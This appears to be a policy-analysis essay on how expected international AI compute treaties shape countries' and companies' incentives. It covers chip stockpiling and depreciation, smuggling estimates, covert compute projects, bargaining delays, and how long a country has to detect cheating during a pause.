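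In Harstad's model, countries that expect a climate treaty can invest less in clean equipment than they would without talks. They expect the negotiated limits to reduce the damage from climate change, so each has less reason to prepare on its own. The harm from lower investment is more likely to outweigh the treaty's benefit when many countries take part and when clean equipment is expensive and lasts a long time.

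Underinvestment can return after the treaty is signed. *Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012) shows that countries invest too little when an agreement is short or close to expiring, because they are thinking about the next round of negotiations. Tighter limits in the current agreement can offset this. If governments have to keep lowering a FLOP threshold, each revision could give countries a new reason to invest less.

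In AI, the closest equivalent to renewable energy is anything that makes a compute cap easier to accept. Software that gets the same result from fewer chips partly fits, but it also lets a country do more dangerous things with the chips it has. Equipment that lets inspectors check a data centre without learning its owner's secrets fits better. A country that had already installed it would find a treaty less burdensome, so its rival could press it for more concessions. Hold-up is therefore a reason to expect countries to prepare too little for a treaty, rather than to build too many chips.

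### Arming before bargaining

In the models so far, each side knows what the other has built. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) examines how the prospect of peace talks changes what two countries do when they arm in secret before a dispute.

Each country decides whether to arm, at a cost k. Each then demands a share of a prize worth 1. If the demands add up to more than the whole prize, the countries fight, and only a fraction w of the prize survives. Two equally strong countries have even odds of winning, while an armed country will probably beat an unarmed one. For a middle range of arming costs, and without talks, each country arms with probability

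q = g − 2k/(1 − w)

Here g is the amount an armed country gains by fighting an unarmed country instead of splitting the prize evenly, divided by the amount it loses by fighting another armed country instead of splitting the prize evenly.

Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize, an armed country beats an unarmed one three times in four, and arming costs 0.06. Then g is 1, and each country arms with 40% probability. They fight only if both are armed, which happens 16% of the time.

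Now suppose they first meet and tell each other whether they are armed, and that this lets two armed countries settle peacefully one time in ten. If they armed as often as before, the chance of war would fall to 14.4%. But only the risk of war with another armed country deters arming, and talks have reduced that risk, so both arm more often until an armed country again faces a 40% risk of war.

| | Chance that each country arms | Chance of war |
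|---|---|---|
| No talks | 40% | 16% |
| Face-to-face talks | 44% | 18% |
| Mediated talks | 36% | 11% |

The last row follows from Meirowitz and colleagues' formulas for the best possible mediator. The mediator hears from each country privately and proposes a split that doesn't always reveal whether the other country is weak. An unarmed country therefore sometimes gets half the prize from an armed one, while an armed country gets no more than it could expect from fighting. This makes arming less attractive, even though the mediator only tries to settle the current dispute and cannot punish anyone for arming.

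This result does not require complete secrecy. Meirowitz and colleagues note that it holds even if the countries know something about each other's strength, as long as some uncertainty remains. In another reading of the model, q is spending on a military technology that may or may not work. The result then holds even if a rival can see all the spending, provided the rival cannot see whether the technology worked. This is closer to AI, where outsiders can count many of the chips but know less about what a country's most advanced models can do.

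If each side could see the other's strength perfectly, this argument would no longer apply, but countries might still arm. In Jackson and Morelli's model (*Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, 2007), countries see each other's weapons before they negotiate, according to Meirowitz and colleagues. Unless war would cause very small or very large losses, countries there switch among "dove", "hawk" and "deterrent" strategies, and war remains possible. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections would increase or reduce arming.

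A larger weakness of the analogy with compute is that, in the model, a failed negotiation means a war that destroys part of the prize, and arming is worthless except as a way to get a larger share. If compute talks fail, both countries keep their chips and continue to earn money from them. The model would be more relevant if both governments expected failure to start a race dangerous enough to make them hesitate to build. Talks that made failure less likely might then encourage building, and how a mediator handled information could matter as much as the limits under discussion.

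### Three caps compared

The table applies the first condition, without the bargaining term, to three kinds of cap. The probability of a cap is 0.3 throughout, and all the values are invented.

| Cap | What the actor adds | Value under the cap (sv) | Value without a cap (u) | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | A chip | 35 | 40 | −1.5 |
| Training cap | A very large model, finished in time | 80 | 20 | +18 |
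| Chip cap at 80% of a historical baseline | A chip bought before the baseline date | 48 | 40 | +2.4 |
| Chip cap at 80% of a historical baseline | A chip bought after the baseline date | 0 | 40 | −12 |
| Equal chip cap for all | A chip, for a country above the cap | 0 | 40 | −12 |
| Equal chip cap for all | A chip, for a country below the cap | 60 | 40 | +6 |

Under a training cap, owners of chips that would have done the largest training runs must compete for other customers, which may lower what the chips earn. A very large model trained before the cap gains value, because rivals can no longer lawfully train one as big. But its owner benefits only if the treaty permits continued use, and the advantage fades as better algorithms improve the models trained below the cap. An expected training cap should therefore lead developers to do large runs sooner, and to buy more chips only if they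 need them to finish before the cap takes effect.

Under a historical baseline, whether an expected cap makes actors buy more or less depends on the baseline date, which buyers have to guess. With an allowance of 80%, a chip breaks even only if the buyer is at least 83% sure that the baseline will fall after the purchase. At any lower confidence, the expected treaty reduces buying. A widespread belief that negotiators will choose an early baseline could discourage a build-up before they agree on a date, while rumours of a late baseline would encourage it.

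An equal cap discourages a country already above it from building more, since it could not use the extra chips. A country below the cap can use everything it buys, but it could also buy those chips after the treaty starts, so it has no need to hurry unless it expects higher prices or a ban on chip sales.

### Leaders and followers

Leaders tend to prefer a historical baseline, which preserves their lead, while followers do better under an equal cap. Each side can try to influence the type of cap before it is settled. A leader that owns far more chips than a proposed equal cap would allow has more to lose by signing, and can use that to demand a higher cap. Its position is similar to that of the country with many coal plants in the hold-up problem.

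Building can also make the treaty less likely, but the condition treats p as fixed. Suppose a leader has 100 chips and expects an allowance of 80% of its baseline. If each chip gains 8 when the cap comes into force and p is 0.3, the expected gain is 240. Adding ten chips before the baseline is set would raise it to 264. But if the build-up makes the follower less willing to accept a historical baseline, p might fall to 0.2, which would reduce the expected gain to 176. A leader that wants such a treaty therefore has a reason to build less, or to hide what it builds.

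A follower's build-up could have the opposite effect. A leader may see little value in a treaty with a country that is far behind, but see more value in one once the gap narrows. How strongly either government would react is unknown, and none of the models above settles it.

### States and companies

A company gains sv and loses u, but it benefits little from better terms for its country. Suppose that owners may use half of their chips under the cap and that each extra chip wins the government terms worth 15. The prospect of a cap lowers the chip's value to the company by 3, so the company buys fewer chips. The government expects to gain 4.5 per extra chip, so it could offset the company's loss with a subsidy of 3 and still gain 1.5. A build-up for bargaining would therefore tend to show up more in subsidies, state orders or cheap electricity than in purchases that companies make on their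 own.

Companies may also compete for shares of a national limit. Suppose a treaty allows a country 900,000 chips, its companies own 1.2 million, and the government lets each company keep 75% of what it has. A small company that adds a chip can then use 75% of it. That share is worth 45 under the cap, while a whole chip is worth 40 without one, so the cap gives the company more reason to build. The national limit stays at 900,000, so the company's gain comes entirely from other companies' allowances.

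The largest companies have less reason to build. If a company already owns half the country's chips, each chip it adds noticeably lowers the percentage that every company may keep, and that percentage also applies to the chips it already owns. Its usable holdings rise by only about 0.375 of a chip, worth 22.5, so it is better off buying fewer chips. Under this rule, the prospect of a cap would encourage small companies to build and discourage the largest ones, even though building could not raise their country's allowance.

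## Can computing capacity be stored up, openly or secretly, before a cap?

Stockpiled chips do not keep as well as stockpiled oil. Some fail, and the rest become expensive to run compared with newer designs. The stockpile also shrinks as a share of the world's compute as manufacturers ship more chips. This last effect reduces an early stockpile's value by far the most, but a cap that stopped new production would end it.

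### How long chips last

The most widely repeated failure rate comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. According to Compute Law Blog, the cluster had 419 unplanned interruptions over 54 days, including 148 caused by processor failures and 72 by failures of the processors' high-bandwidth memory. Those 220 failures amount to 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. At that rate, three quarters of a stockpile of chips would still work after three years and 57% after six. The true loss was probably lower, because an interruption doesn't always mean that a chip has died.

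Other evidence on service life is limited. Shilov reported in Tom's Hardware that an unnamed Google architect thinks data-centre chips last one to three years, or longer if they are used less. The software engineer and blogger Sean Goedecke collects claims that chips last longer than this. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020, and Google says that some of its own AI chips (TPUs) still run at full use after eight years. An anonymous commenter reported that an academic cluster lost under 20% of its chips in six years, or less than 4% a year. None of this is strong evidence, partly because Amazon and Google rent out old chips and have an interest in the chips' reputation. Epoch AI assumes a typical life of three to six years for Nvidia chips, which fits most of the claims.

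Owners often have reason to retire chips that still work, because a data centre with a fixed power supply can earn several times as much from the same electricity by installing newer ones (Princeton CITP, *AI Chip Lifespans*, 2025). *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a three-year-old chip does about 36% as much computing per watt as a new one.

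Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson estimates that chips lose 85 to 90% of their market value within three to four years, according to Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*. Investors disagree about how quickly companies should write chips off. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Michael Burry warned that large technology firms would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro called such fears overstated.

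Chips with a low resale price can still be useful for the work that a treaty would restrict. The American think tank IFP found that earlier generations of chips were used to train the most advanced models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

### A shrinking share of a growing total

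The world's stock of AI compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to figures published with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. It also estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5 times a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s.

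Suppose a country holds 1% of the world's compute a year before a treaty is due to be signed, and world compute doubles every six months. If the country buys nothing more, its share falls to 0.25% by the signing, even though all its chips still work. World compute probably doesn't grow that fast. The rate is close to that of the largest training runs, which have grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to the think tank CFR. The table shows how a 1% share shrinks at this rate and at two slower ones.

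| Growth of world compute | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Triples every year | 0.33% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Doubles every 9 months | 0.40% | 0.16% | 0.06% |

Failures add little to this. If f is the share of a country's chips that fail each year, g is the factor by which the world's working stock grows each year, and s is the starting share, the share after t years is

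s × [(1 − f)/g]ᵗ

If total computing capacity doubles every nine months, a country that holds 1% of it and adds no chips will hold 0.40% after a year, or 0.36% if 9% of its chips fail in that time. Even if none failed, the country would need to multiply its stock by 2.5 each year to keep its share.

Buying early is also expensive. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, so the money that buys 100,000 H100-equivalents today would buy 130,000 a year from now. The early buyer gets an extra year's use of the chips, but if it keeps them in a warehouse until there is a treaty, it ends up with a smaller stock for the same money. A buyer that wants a large stock on a particular date should buy as late as it safely can. The main reason to buy sooner is that sales might stop.

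### What a freeze on new chips would change

Suppose a country has 0.40% of the world's compute when a treaty takes effect. If the treaty limits training but allows chip sales to continue, and world compute keeps doubling every nine months, that stock falls to 0.025% of the total within three years. If the treaty bans new AI chips everywhere, the stock remains at 0.40% of the total because everyone's chips fail at about the same rate, so its share is sixteen times what it would be if sales continued.

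An undeclared stock's share of computing capacity could rise over time. If a treaty made declared owners cut their holdings by 20%, a hidden stock with a 0.40% share would then have 0.50%. If instead chips in use failed at 9% a year and stored chips never failed, which is probably too optimistic about storage, a stored stock's share would grow from 0.40% to 0.64% after five years.

A freeze would also keep old chips in service. Owners retire working chips because they can replace them with better ones. If nobody could buy replacements, owners would have reason to run old chips until they broke or cost more in electricity than they earned. A chip's useful life would then depend on how long it physically lasts, which may be considerably longer than accountants assume.

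The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, has a draft treaty with notes that discuss banning all new AI chips if governments cannot monitor production and prevent smuggling. A ban would reduce the risk of further diversion because there would be no new chips to divert, but it would also preserve the value of chips already diverted. Buyers who expected the ban would also have more reason to buy chips before it took effect.

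### How quickly a country could add chips

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory and packaging that joins the two, so a shortage of any one delays the finished product. TSMC and the main memory suppliers reported in 2026 that demand for all the core inputs far exceeded supply, according to IFP, and some customers offered double the regular price. IFP concludes that the 250,000 H200s Nvidia had made for China probably took manufacturing capacity away from American customers.

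Even a crash programme might not add much to the world's total compute. Berg and Ho estimated that the United States could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if it spent as large a share of its economy on AI as it had spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. But they projected this from Nvidia's existing sales trend and assumed that the government would combine the resulting American stock in one project, so much of the gain came from chips that companies would have bought anyway. They also left out the effect of the extra demand on prices.

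Berg and Ho expected chips to run short before electricity, since they put the project's power needs at 7.4 gigawatts (GW) and found 8.8 GW of newly planned gas generation for 2027. Their estimate of the power needs looks low because it multiplies the chips' power draw by 0.4, the fraction of peak computing speed they reach in training. A chip computing at 40% of its peak can still draw most of its full power. Without that factor, the project would need about 18 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the existing stock needs more than 10 GW, which implies a similar number for the project. Power could therefore limit a sudden build-up sooner than Berg and Ho expected, especially since plants above 3 GW have taken around five years to build.

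Export controls also limit what China can buy abroad, and its own industry is behind. Epoch AI expects neither Huawei's planned chips nor the growth of Chinese memory production to close the gap with Nvidia this decade. Chinese firms can store components too, and IFP reports that Huawei stockpiled processor dies and memory before controls took effect.

### Assets that keep better than chips

A country preparing for a cap can also accumulate things that a chip count would miss. They differ in how they age and in how the two kinds of limit affect them.

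| Asset | What reduces its value over time | Under a training cap | Under a freeze on new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Failures, newer designs, growth of world compute | Owner keeps them but cannot use them for the largest runs | Share of world compute stops falling |
| Trained models | Better algorithms, rivals' newer models | Rivals cannot lawfully train one as large | Owner keeps them but needs chips to run them |
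| Algorithms | Leaks, rivals' discoveries | More valuable, since each FLOP must achieve more | More valuable for the same reason |
| Data | Newer or better data | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Chip factories | Newer manufacturing processes | Unaffected | Cannot make AI chips while the ban lasts |
| Power connections | Very little | Unaffected | Harder to fill with chips |

Power connections hold their value especially well because more efficient chips do more computing with the same power. At the ratio in Epoch's figures, 1 GW runs about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If energy efficiency rises by 40% a year, the same connection will run about 4.1 million in three years. A country that expects an agreement to be short-lived might do better to build substations now and buy chips later, provided that someone is still allowed to sell them.

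Factories have a similar advantage. The notes to the *If Anyone Builds It* draft say that chips last only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for many. They suggest stricter limits on chip-making equipment than on chips, because a country could join a treaty, build up a supply chain as a member and then withdraw. In the bargaining models, a factory improves a country's outside option for longer than chips do, though it takes longer to build and is hard to hide.

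A plain training cap lets owners keep all six assets and stops only new runs above the limit. People who want AI development to slow down disagree about whether a cap should also restrict algorithms. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends holding back algorithmic progress while allowing compute to grow, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a published idea. A commenter on the project's announcement replied that the plan does too little to stop researchers from spreading new ideas. He thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If the first commenter is right, counting chips before a treaty is a poor way to predict who would be ahead after it.

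### Training early or holding chips

A trained model is a file. It doesn't wear out, its owner can copy it at almost no cost, and it doesn't count towards a limit on chips, so training models before a cap looks like a better hedge than buying chips and waiting.

An owner can train a model before the cap and still keep most of its chips for later, because training does not use them up. In a year, 100,000 H100s can train a model above even the loosest published cap. Even at a 9% annual failure rate, the owner would finish the year with the model and 91,000 working chips. If it had stored the chips instead, it would have a few thousand more of them and no model. The main cost of training early is the income the owner could have earned that year by renting the chips to customers.

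How long a model trained before the cap keeps its advantage depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP, and better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of ability to one third of the previous year's figure (an invented rate). A model trained earlier with 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, would lose its lead over new models trained under the cap after about four years. If the treaty also slowed research, so that the requirement fell only to two thirds of the previous year's figure, the lead would last about eleven years. Limits on algorithm research therefore increase the benefit of training early, just as a freeze on new chips increases the benefit of already holding chips.

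Training a large model before a cap takes effect could fail as a hedge for several reasons. A treaty might forbid the use of existing models above the threshold, although in the *AI 2040* scenario governments pause all new training runs in 2029 while existing models keep running (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). A rival might steal the model, which is far easier than stealing 100,000 chips. There may also be too little time to train it. Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could do a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, 200 times the loosest published cap, but they warned that so large a jump needs preliminary experiments that more hardware would not speed up. A developer that heard in June of a cap due in December could probably bring forward a run it had already prepared, but could hardly train a model a hundred times larger than any it had attempted.

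Stockpiling chips is the better hedge against the agreement failing. If the treaty collapses after five years, a model trained before it was signed may be far behind what new algorithms make possible, and the country with more working chips can train a replacement sooner. For a country that expects the treaty to last and to allow existing models, early training seems the better choice. It is also harder to prevent, since inspectors can count chips afterwards but cannot undo a training run.

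An owner that intends to obey a training cap has little reason to hide chips, because it is allowed to keep them openly. Secret chips are mainly useful to a country that plans to break the cap or fears that its rival will.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

The nearest thing to evidence on hidden stocks is the smuggling of AI chips into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's compute at the time and a third of China's.

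Epoch combined two estimates. The first starts with chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, allows for false allegations, and scales up for undetected cases. It gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each handles, and gives about 700,000.

The estimate from diversion depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, for which Epoch uses a median of 25%, guided partly by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had correctly identified 150,000 chips, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% and about 190,000 at 80%. The evidence also comes mostly from two cases, the US indictment of Supermicro employees and press reports about the cloud provider Megaspeed, which account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the alleged cases. Courts have yet to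 rule on most of the allegations, and the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth of servers as reaching China, out of $2.5 billion in alleged diversions.

The combined interval may be too narrow. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either estimate alone (180,000 and 230,000), because Epoch averaged random draws from the two, and high draws from one partly offset low draws from the other. This method is reasonable if the two estimates' errors are unrelated. But both estimates rely on some of the same reporting, and a mistake in that reporting would push both in the same direction.

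Two earlier estimates are of similar size. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025 and reached a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. Because Epoch's own grey-market model also follows Grunewald and Fist closely, these estimates offer less independent support than they appear to.

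Searches of official records have found far fewer chips. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 diverted shipments worth a total of about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. At the $30,000 or so that the institutions paid per chip, the shipments would contain about 450 chips, around a thousandth of Epoch's estimate of 466,000. C4ADS did not set out to measure the whole trade, so its numbers don't refute the larger estimates, but they do show that much of the modelled total rests on inference.

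There is also no sign that a future treaty motivated the smuggling. *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* cites serving and former officials from several governments, speaking anonymously, who said that China's Ministry of State Security has run a campaign to acquire advanced chips for at least two years, with the aim of overcoming export controls. China has called related espionage allegations a fabrication. A smuggled chip might also end up in an ordinary commercial data centre, where its owner could declare it if a treaty came. The smuggling estimates therefore measure evasion of American export controls, not the separate problem of hiding chips from treaty inspectors.

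### Estimates of a secret project

*AI 2040* comes closest to estimating a secret build-up before a treaty. Its supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader in an online discussion of the plan, considers a Chinese effort to divert compute that begins one year before a deal. It estimates that the effort would acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before subtracting any that inspectors might find later. The supplement assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

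Hamamoto reports that, in the scenario, 2,800 H100-equivalents make up 0.001% of world compute when owners declare their holdings, which implies a world total of about 280 million. The median hidden stock would be about 0.5% of that total. The chips that Epoch thinks smugglers brought into China through 2025 would be at most 0.24% of it, even if all of them still worked.

The supplement's range may be too low. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which is above the top of that range and about 2% of the world's stock at the end of the year. However, the range excludes smuggling that left clear evidence, as some of this did, and the plan assumes stricter enforcement before the deal. Anyone who doubts that enforcement would improve much still has reason to expect a larger hidden stock.

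The plan's optimism also depends on governments being able to find nearly all AI compute. Rodriguez and Cox's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the plan's estimate that about 99% of it sits in large data centres that owners could declare. In the scenario, each side becomes confident within a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Today's public data are much less complete, since Epoch could trace only about 78% of the chips it counted to their owners. Most of the rest are probably in ordinary use, and governments could demand records that researchers never see, but nobody has yet tried to account for 99% of the world's chips.

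A very large hidden stock is less plausible because running it would take so much electricity. At today's average efficiency, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw about 1 GW when running together. If efficiency keeps improving, the same capacity bought in 2028 might need 0.4 GW, which is still the output of a sizeable power station. Chips in storage would draw no power, but they could not be used for training.

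How dangerous a hidden 0.5% of the world's compute would be depends on whether the rest keeps growing. In *AI 2040*, the world's declared compute grows to 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034. A hidden 1.5 million would then be 0.0025% of the total, so *AI 2040* expects a covert project to fall behind. Under a treaty that froze the world's stock at 280 million, the same chips would still be about 0.5%, and they could be used for training runs that no signatory could lawfully match. Running continuously at half their peak speed, 1.5 million H100s would reach the loosest published training cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, in about 15 days.

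## Why do governments keep waiting, and what does compute growth do to a later deal?

Two governments that want a compute agreement may still postpone it, even though delay makes the agreement worse for both. Governments often spend years negotiating agreements that would benefit all of them. They may be fighting over the terms, protecting secrets, or expecting their own position to improve. Meanwhile, new chips and algorithms keep changing what the deal would have to do.

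### Holding out for better terms

Negotiators usually have several possible treaties that they would all prefer to no treaty, but they disagree about which is best. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two phases. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then they have to enforce it. Earlier theorists concentrated on enforcement and argued that states keep their promises more readily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other later. Fearon accepts this but shows that a long future also makes bargaining harder, because states have more at stake in the terms of a deal that will last longer.

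His model has two states and two possible deals, and each state prefers a different one. Both hold out until one gives in, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime. Neither knows when the other will give in. In equilibrium, each is just likely enough to give in that the other is indifferent between giving in now and waiting.

In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 1 a year more to a state than the worse one, and a state without an agreement loses 5 a year compared with the worse deal. Leaders discount the future by 10% a year, so the better deal is worth 10 more in total. Losing 5 a year for a chance at that 10 makes sense only if the other side concedes at a rate of one half per year. Since both sides concede at that rate, the average standoff lasts a year, and 63% end within a year. With these numbers, the model allows no slower pace of agreement.

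If leaders discounted the future by only 5%, the better deal would be worth 20 and the average standoff would last two years. In general,

average delay = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are the yearly values of the two deals to state 1, and state 2 gets 1 − x or 1 − y. The discount rate is r, and c₁ and c₂ are what states 1 and 2 lose each year without a deal. If each lost 0.5 a year instead of 5, the average delay would be ten years. Compute talks may be closer to this slower case, since chips earn money now while the harm from unrestricted AI is uncertain and mostly in the future.

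The model also implies that states will settle faster if the gains from a deal last only a few years. A three-year cap should therefore be easier to negotiate than permanent allowances, although Harstad's work suggests that short agreements discourage countries from preparing for the next one.

The restriction to two deals matters because standard bargaining models predict an immediate agreement when states can propose any compromise and know how badly the other needs one. Long standoffs can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a state can wait to show that it doesn't need one. Jakob and Lessmann (2011), in *Signaling in International Environmental Agreements*, similarly find that a country can delay action to show credibly that it gains little from environmental protection. A government that hurried to sign a compute treaty might look eager, and its rival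 could then ask for more.

States also have no reason to bargain seriously if they think nobody could enforce the result. Fearon expects them to discuss monitoring, make vague commitments or not negotiate at all. The promises the United States and China made in late 2026 fit this description, but two governments that saw little danger in AI could also have made them. Fearon also warns that the history of past treaties makes enforcement seem less of an obstacle than it is, because serious negotiations mostly take place where enforcement looks feasible.

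### When the date is part of the dispute

Beccherle and Tirole took the delay as given, while *The Timing of Climate Agreements under Multiple Externalities* (Schmidt and Strausz, 2011) examined how the timing of cooperation affects whether it can hold. In the model, two countries can limit emissions and invest in research, but they cannot pay each other. A long-term agreement encourages research, which increases the benefit of cooperating. But when the countries differ, the agreement also shifts benefits from one to the other, and the loser may refuse to commit. The paper finds that the kind of difference between the countries matters more than its size.

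Suppose, in the case of AI, that country A wants country B to limit its compute, and B wants A to do safety research that both could use. If they sign before A does the research, each has something to offer. Once A has published it, B has what it wanted and no reason to accept a limit, so A should insist on an early agreement. If A instead wanted both the limit and the research from B, B would have no reason to sign at either date, and A would have to offer something else.

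### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is rare because of inspection itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises their argument that the openness that proves compliance can also threaten a country's security. A government might want a limit and trust its rival to observe it under inspection, but still refuse to let inspectors in.

The security risk of inspecting compute depends on what inspectors must see. Counting chips reveals the size and location of a data centre, which could help a saboteur. Auditing a training run could also reveal the owner's algorithms or military projects. Governments may therefore find a cap on chips easier to accept than a cap on training.

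Better equipment could remove some of this conflict. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a security processor, built into each AI chip, that could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used. But governments would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie think that existing commercial designs would often be too insecure, and that suspicious states might insist on designing a new one together.

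### Signing while ahead

A country that expects to win an AI race may see little reason to accept equality with its rival. Aarne and Petrie set the value of an equal agreement to each side at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. In their model, a country prefers to stay out if

(value of winning) × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × (chance of winning) > 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for the value of winning and 10% for the risk of catastrophe in a race. With those values, a country signs only if its chance of winning is below 74%. They argue that even a country with an 80% chance might sign under plausible assumptions. With their example values it would not, because racing would be worth 1.08 and a deal 1. It would sign if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%.

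The follower could also offer better terms. With a 20% chance of winning, it expects only 0.27 from a race, so it could give up the 0.08 that the leader needs and still be far better off. A large lead therefore affects the terms of a deal more than whether one is possible, provided the follower has something the leader wants.

Both sides could still put off signing if each expects a better deal later. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of winning, and the two countries would split the gain from a deal evenly. An agreement now would be worth about 1.14 to the leader and 0.87 to the follower. But the leader expects its chance to rise to 80% within a year, which would make a deal worth 1.41 to it, and the follower expects to catch up, which would make a deal worth 1 to it. They cannot both be right, but each would accept a year's delay that reduced its payoff by 0.1.

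Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI. This preference makes racing more attractive, but their model leaves it out, so the model somewhat overstates how willing governments are to sign an agreement.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about who is reluctant. The preprint models two countries that each choose either to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and make it safe. The main variable is how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The table applies the preprint's formulas to a winner-takes-all contest that the stronger side usually wins.

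| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Both pausing is stable if catastrophe costs at least | Both racing is stable if catastrophe costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 60% | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 2.9 |

In this model, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would match a rival's pause even if it rated the harm from a catastrophe at only 0.04. The follower would keep racing unless it rated that harm at 3.1 or more. They differ because a pause preserves the lead. The leader still has an 80% chance of winning after a mutual pause, so it gives up very little, while the follower can no longer catch up by cutting corners.

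The two models therefore reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different treaties. Aarne and Petrie's agreement makes the countries equal, so the leader hesitates. Roussel and colleagues' pause locks in the gap, so the follower hesitates instead. A compute treaty with equal chip allowances would resemble Aarne and Petrie's agreement, while one with allowances based on past holdings would resemble Roussel and colleagues' pause.

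Roussel and colleagues describe racing as dominant when the countries are nearly level. But under their formulas, racing and a mutual pause are both stable for equal rivals when the catastrophe cost is between 1.6 and 8.9. In that range, each country would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and race if it did not. A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause between equals becomes stable at a catastrophe cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. The countries choose only once in this model, so it can't show whether either would gain by waiting a few years.

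### How long a country has to respond

A signed agreement must also hold when countries are tempted to cheat. If one country secretly resumes AI development during a pause, the other has to find out and restart its own programme before the cheater's advance becomes decisive. Gan calls the time available for this the "response window" and asks how it changes as compute grows.

In Gan's main example, a follower starts six months behind a leader. It advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which at first account for 81% of its progress. It has fewer methods left to pick up as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months instead of six to catch a leader that has stopped.

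AI development stops during the pause, but compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that begins cheating later therefore has more chips to close the same gap. It could catch up in 8.61 months if it begins after one year of the pause, and in 5.74 months if it begins after two.

Each country gets 2.5 from a pause and 1 from an open race, before paying for monitoring. A cheater gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, but only 1 if the rival does and restarts. Compared with keeping to the pause, cheating therefore gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if detected. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection within the response window reaches 32%.

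A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same 32%. With Gan's cost figures, deterring cheating costs each country about 10.3 divided by the window in months. Neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, which is its gain from a pause instead of a race, so an agreement can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost to each country | Gain left after paying it |
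|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

In the model, cooperation remains possible until month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until at least month 31.8, when the pause is too close to its end for the model to apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never start cooperating. The leader could count on the agreement only until month 10.9 if it needed two months to restart after discovering a violation, or if compute doubled every three months.

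If governments agreed to match each other's safety research, cooperation would be safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's example, this extends the agreement to month 25.5.

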